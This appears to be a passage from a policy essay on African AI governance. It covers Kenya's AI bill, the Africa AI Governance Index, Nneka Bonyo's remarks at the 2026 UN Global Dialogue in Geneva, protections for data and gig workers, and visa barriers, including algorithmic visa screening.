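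The bill would create an Office of the AI Commissioner and regulate deepfakes. It also covers human oversight, retraining workers and assessing the effects of AI on jobs. Its four risk classes follow the EU's, as the law firm Oraro explains in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*. However, Kenya's bill names agriculture among the high-risk fields, and the EU's list of high-risk uses does not. That makes sense in a country where so many people depend on farming, but it could put a phone app that identifies maize diseases in the same class as software that screens hospital patients.

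The bill leaves the criteria for classifying risk to later regulations, so a developer could not tell from the bill alone how a system would be classified. Oraro is concerned that Kenya's economy consists mainly of small businesses with little money or legal expertise for compliance. Gichana reports similar worries about duplicate licences and broad criminal penalties. Yilma and Mutung'u go further, arguing that copying the European model will not work in Africa.

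Others think detailed regulation would be premature. *Vodacom and Bowmans Call for African-Shaped, Phased Approach to AI Regulation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Vodacom, a large African telecoms company, and the law firm Bowmans want governments to introduce rules in phases and build them around African conditions. Their position sounds much like Bonyo's, but the rules might restrict Vodacom, and an appeal to local conditions can support lighter regulation as easily as better protection.

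The bill is hardly premature, at least for lending. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2027* (2026), a University of Nairobi analysis, notes that Kenya's mobile lenders already use algorithms to decide who gets credit and on what terms. The analysis instead objects that the bill deals with AI's effects on individuals but neglects its effects on the country.

Lawyers Hub warns that the bill's credibility depends on whether the commissioner has proper funding from the first day. The shortages at Kenya's data protection authority suggest that underfunding is a serious risk, and a second regulator might compete with the first for the same few specialists. Cenfri's *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa* recommends giving sector regulators a larger part in data governance to relieve overstretched authorities. Kenya's central bank already licenses digital lenders, so it could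 inspect their credit-scoring systems while the commissioner handled uses with no obvious regulator.

Kenya could also copy less of the EU Act and still use it as a model. *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules*, by ECDPM, a European think tank on relations with Africa, calls the Act "a useful model for both regions". The quotation refers to risk assessments for high-risk systems such as biometric identification, not to every European requirement. ECDPM also wants stronger regulators and locally developed AI, so its position is closer to that of Lawyers Hub than the quotation suggests.

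Under the EU Act, a public body must assess the effects of many high-risk systems on people's rights before using them. It must identify who might be harmed, explain how staff will supervise the system and plan what to do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. Kenya could require the same before a ministry introduces facial recognition, while setting simpler paperwork for small software companies. Bonyo recommended this kind of selective borrowing in 2024.

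### South Africa's withdrawn draft

South Africa's experience shows that a national text is not necessarily better than a borrowed one. The government withdrew its Draft National AI Policy in April 2026, after it emerged that the published document contained AI-generated academic and legal references. Lawyers Hub responded that policymakers should meet the same verification standards they demand from the companies they regulate.

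An official with access to a law library could easily have met that standard by looking up each reference before publication. Carrying out a policy takes more resources. Zimbabwe launched a national AI strategy with several new institutions in 2026, but none of them was operating yet when Lawyers Hub published its report in May.

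## Visas, workers and the UN Global Dialogue of July 2026

On 7 July 2026, eight weeks after the Nairobi launch, Bonyo and Óscar López, Spain's minister for digital transformation, co-chaired the human rights session of the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Bonyo talked less about the content of AI rules than about the people missing from the discussion, especially African workers and anyone who could not get a visa.

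The fullest record of the session is the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, an unofficial transcript generated by speech-recognition software. It misspells names, including Bonyo's, and does not label the speakers. The opening remarks are certainly hers, because she introduces herself, and the closing speaker mentions representing Lawyers Hub.

### Bonyo's remarks as co-chair

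Bonyo opened by announcing the Africa AI Governance Index, which Lawyers Hub had launched that week. She said she wanted to speak for "the gig workers who are managed by algorithms in Kenya", and she acknowledged the Africans in the room who had struggled to get visas. López, speaking through an interpreter, warned that without action the Global South would become "a battery for the greater powers" and a mere supplier of data.

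In her closing remarks Bonyo asked, "who finances human rights?" The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which she had thanked in her opening, partly finances her own work. Nighat Dad, who founded the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, told the session that work like her organisation's had no secure funding and that policymakers treated the results as anecdotes. The organisation has run a helpline for ten years and documented more than 23,000 cases of technology-facilitated abuse, mostly against women, girls and young people.

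Neither woman said who should pay. The capacity fund that Lawyers Hub proposed in May could cover some of this work, but only if it were open to civil society groups as well as regulators.

### The Africa AI Governance Index

The index measures how well African states are equipped to govern AI. Lawyers Hub asked 97 fellows, including academics, lawyers and technologists working in their home countries, to score 54 states on 80 indicators each. Each of the resulting 4,320 scores links to evidence, and the scores are grouped under eight weighted headings.

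Every part of the continent scored highest on strategy and lowest on implementation. About 15 states had adopted a national AI framework, and 24 more were drafting one. Lawyers Hub had counted nine national strategies or policies in August 2024, so governments have been writing them quickly. But very few had a protected budget, an independent oversight body or a way to measure results. Lawyers Hub concludes that the next phase is about "budgets and staff, not more documents".

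This finding does more for the part of Bonyo's case that concerns skills and money than for her campaign for seats in Geneva.

The low implementation scores may be slightly misleading. A strategy is usually public and easy to find, while evidence that a ministry has hired inspectors may be in an unpublished budget. Scorers in different countries may also judge similar evidence differently. The links to evidence are a strength of the method because they let outsiders check for this.

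Bonyo told the session that the index was the first assessment to cover everyone on the continent. That claim is too broad, because the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, covers 195 countries, according to Kessben Online's *African AI Governance Index Launches First Continental Intelligence Platform* (2026). That almost certainly includes every African state, although the Oxford index mainly measures how ready governments are to use AI.

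A Ghana-based rival, the African AI Governance Index Foundation, has nearly the same name. It launched in Accra in February 2026 with an online tracker of AI policy in 54 countries, but was then scoring only ten countries, as a pilot. Lawyers Hub may therefore have been the first African organisation to publish governance scores for the whole continent, a narrower but still creditable claim.

The two projects look very similar. Both use 80 indicators under eight weighted headings, including "Strategy & Vision" and "Implementation & Impact". It is unclear whether the organisations worked together or one drew on the other's method. In the Ghanaian version, strategy counts for 15% of the total and implementation for 10%, so a government could score more for an excellent plan than for carrying it out.

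The Global Index on Responsible AI is older than either, but has gaps in its African coverage. The first edition, from the Global Center on AI Governance, covered 138 countries, 41 of them African. Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people* reports that the second edition, released on 8 July 2026, covered 135 countries, 39 of them African, and that only six of the 39 scored above the global average. The African average was 21.79 out of 100, against 35 worldwide, according to Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026).

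African states are further behind, but a world average of 35 suggests that governments everywhere promise more than they deliver on AI.

### Gig workers and data workers

Bonyo spoke about gig workers and data workers. Gig workers, such as drivers and couriers, get their jobs through an app, which may assign trips, set fares and suspend drivers whose ratings fall. Data workers help build and clean up AI systems by labelling images, grading a chatbot's answers or removing violent material. Bonyo mentioned "the mental health toll" of training models.

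Some evidence for that toll comes from Kenya. In December 2024 *The Guardian* reported that a psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook content in Nairobi. They were suing Facebook's owner, Meta, and the contractor that employed them, so they are not a representative sample of data workers. They also screened posts rather than trained a chatbot. But the two jobs can involve similar material, because training a model to recognise abuse requires people to label examples of it.

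Lawyers Hub found that none of the African national AI strategies it assessed explicitly addressed the conditions of data labelling or platform work. Across the continent, scores were also near the bottom for bias audits and for protecting workers whose jobs AI changes.

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, adopted a treaty that could help, Convention No. 193 on decent work in the platform economy. It binds only countries that ratify it, and Lawyers Hub wants African states to do so. Even if they do, it might not cover someone who labels data in an office for an outsourcing company, since that person may be an ordinary employee and not a platform worker.

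At the Geneva session, a speaker from the Tech Global Institute, a policy organisation, asked governments to extend existing labour protections to both groups, including across borders. Cross-border protection matters because a worker in Nairobi may have a contract with a local company while a client in California sets the targets and pace.

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said human oversight requires an identified person with the authority, competence, time, independence and power to change a system's decision or stop the system. This is a useful test for the apps. If an app suspended a driver by mistake, a support agent who could only resend the automatic message would fail the test, while one who could read the trip records and restore the account that day might pass.

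### The visa argument

An AI worker who should have been at the session, named in the transcript as Freedom Mwangi, was absent. One of the co-chairs, almost certainly Bonyo, said Mwangi had been unable to get a visa.

Bonyo had been making this argument since at least 2024. She told Botti-Lodovico that limited mobility and limited access to capital were among the greatest barriers for African women in AI. Some women need their husband's permission under local law to apply for a visa. Entrepreneurs lose the chance to meet investors in Silicon Valley, and lawyers and policymakers miss UN meetings. She proposed then that international institutions provide travel funding and visa support.

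Bonyo argues that the people whom AI affects are missing when officials discuss the rules, because meetings on AI governance happen in a few rich cities and consulates refuse visas to African applicants more often than to most others.

The meetings are concentrated, but probably less than Bonyo suggested. She told the session that 51% of the year's AI governance conversations had happened in Geneva, citing a report by a Geneva organisation whose name she had forgotten. The report has not been found, and any such percentage would depend on what counts as a conversation, including whether a lunchtime webinar counts the same as a two-day UN meeting.

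The claim also became broader as others repeated it. In *The Future of AI Is Being Written. Is Africa Holding the Pen?*, Muriithi (2026) recalled Bonyo saying that more than half of the world's AI governance conversations happen in Geneva, but did not limit this to one year.

*Geneva AI Governance Week* (2026), from the IPU, the international association of parliaments, called that week in Geneva in July 2026 the largest concentration of international AI governance activity to date. The separate series of AI summits has moved to a new country each time. It goes to Geneva in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*. No African country has hosted one of these summits, although more than 1,000 people attended a separate Global AI Summit for Africa in Kigali in 2025.

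The evidence on refusals is stronger. Switzerland belongs to the Schengen area, a group of European countries with a common short-stay visa. In 2024, Schengen countries' consulates refused about 15% of applications worldwide, but 45% to 47% of those made in Nigeria, Ghana and Senegal, according to European Commission statistics.

These figures cover tourists and people visiting relatives as well as conference delegates. A diplomat with a UN invitation is probably much more likely to get a visa than the average applicant. Nationality alone doesn't explain the pattern. Refusal rates tend to be higher in poorer countries, partly because consulates look for savings and a steady job as signs that a visitor will go home. South African applicants are refused far less often than Nigerians.

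But the income test disadvantages the very people Bonyo wanted to attend. A gig worker has irregular earnings, probably little in the bank and no employer to write a letter. The statistics also leave out anyone who decided the fee and paperwork were not worth the risk.

The third step is the hardest to test. Mwangi's case shows that visas kept at least one worker out. Six governments spoke during the session (Ireland, Slovenia, Uruguay, Poland, Brazil and South Korea), and none was African. South Africa's deputy communications minister was on the list but did not come forward. Neither did Bulgaria's ambassador or a Finnish researcher, who as EU citizens would not have needed visas, so a speaker's absence is weak evidence of a visa problem.

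Africans did take part in the Dialogue, including a Moroccan minister who sat on the first panel and the director of Research ICT Africa, who spoke from the floor. Muriithi, who is Kenyan, attended through a fellowship that chose 15 people worldwide. This suggests that the kind of support Bonyo wanted in 2024 can work, at least on a small scale.

The published attendance totals for the Dialogue don't show how many participants were African or how many were workers. The two diplomats who chaired it counted 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. One count may include people who registered but didn't attend. The UN could answer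 much of Bonyo's question by publishing attendance by region and asking those who dropped out why they did.

### Algorithms in visa decisions

By 2026 Bonyo wanted more than travel grants and called for "algorithmic openness around visa processes". She spoke of algorithms that "already determine whether people travel or not".

That goes further than the public evidence, which in the best-known cases shows software sorting the applications and an official making the decision. Britain's Home Office used a tool that graded applicants red, amber or green, partly by nationality, but dropped it in August 2020 when facing a legal challenge. In 2023 the investigative group Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper NRC revealed that the Dutch foreign ministry had been scoring Schengen visa applicants on details such as nationality, sex and age to decide who needed closer checks.

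Sorting can still change who gets a visa. In an invented example, 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and 100 applications from each are weak enough to refuse. The software marks the first country as high-risk, so officers check its applications closely and refuse 90 of the weak ones, while they check the second country's quickly and refuse 50. The refusal rates are 9% and 5%, although the applicants were equally good. If the software is trained on those refusals, it will rate the first country as nearly twice as risky as the second the next year.

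In this example, the officers made every decision and no individual refusal was wrong, so an applicant who appealed would find no error. Only someone who could compare the checks and results for both countries would see the bias. This makes Bonyo's demand for openness sensible, even if her description of the algorithms is too strong.

Other speakers at the session offered partial remedies. Elizabeth Tan of the UN refugee agency said that a person whose asylum or border case involves AI may not know how officials reached a decision or how to challenge it. She asked for bias testing, clear explanations and accessible ways to complain. The Dutch digital economy minister described a public register of the algorithms the government uses and an assessment that helps public bodies identify human rights risks.

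A similar register for visas could list the data each tool uses, the refusal rate for each risk grade and the official who can override the grade. If governments object that too much detail would help dishonest applicants, they could keep the exact scoring rules secret and still let an independent auditor test whether officers treated similar applications alike.

Bonyo is now working on this subject at Harvard Kennedy School, which lists her 2026–27 project as "The age of surveillance mobility: Visa regimes, algorithmic vetting and the extraction imperative". The phrase "extraction imperative" comes from the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff, who uses it for technology companies' drive to collect ever more data about people. The title suggests that Bonyo will study what visa systems take from applicants as well as whom they turn away. Good evidence on how consulates use these tools in Africa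 would fill a gap.

### What a place at the Dialogue is worth

Even someone who gets a visa may have little influence, because the Dialogue makes no binding rules. CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* (2026) quotes its mandate, which is "to discuss international cooperation" and share good practice. The human rights session fed into the chairs' summary, which no government has to follow.

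Speaking time was also short. The organisers set a timer and warned that microphones would switch off automatically. Tan had promised three safeguards for refugees, but her time ran out during the second. A worker who had spent months getting a visa might have had about the same amount of time to speak.

Companies had better access at the G7. In roughly the same six weeks, its summit in Évian, France, brought executives from leading AI companies to the leaders' table, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Leaders who control budgets and export rules can act on what they hear there without waiting for 193 countries to agree.

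Still, the IPU expects the common understandings that emerge from Geneva to set the terms for national AI laws. This is plausible, since many African privacy laws follow a European model. Ministries, particularly those with few specialists, can copy phrases from a UN summary into the first draft of a law.

Africans also hold some senior positions. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda co-chairs the AI for Good Global Commission, a new body under the UN's telecommunications agency, with Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce. The commission has forty members from governments, business and international organisations (Munga, 2026, *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*). As co-chair, Kagame can help set the agenda, which gives him more influence than a short speech would, but his role does not help a data labeller who wants to describe the job in person.

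Participants at a follow-up meeting on 8 July had similar doubts. According to the Global Network Initiative, they wanted to know more about how the organisers chose the Dialogue's agenda and inputs, and discussed what inclusion would require beyond symbolic participation. If workers could help choose the questions months beforehand, they would have some influence whether or not they travelled.

The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, according to Compare the Cloud's *Geneva Digital Week closes with a new global AI governance body* (2026). Participants will then face American visa rules instead of Swiss ones. Under a 1947 agreement with the UN, the United States must not obstruct travel to UN headquarters by government representatives, recognised non-governmental organisations or people the UN invites on official business. Even so, the United States denied visas to Palestinian officials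 before the General Assembly in September 2025.

Other travellers have less protection. A presidential proclamation of December 2025 suspended ordinary visitor visas for citizens of Nigeria and several other African countries, including Senegal and Tanzania, but exempted most diplomatic visas. Kenya was not included. If those restrictions still apply in May 2027, a Nigerian minister could probably attend, while a Nigerian gig worker who needed a visitor visa could not. An early invitation from the UN would give the worker a stronger claim to enter than a letter from a charity.
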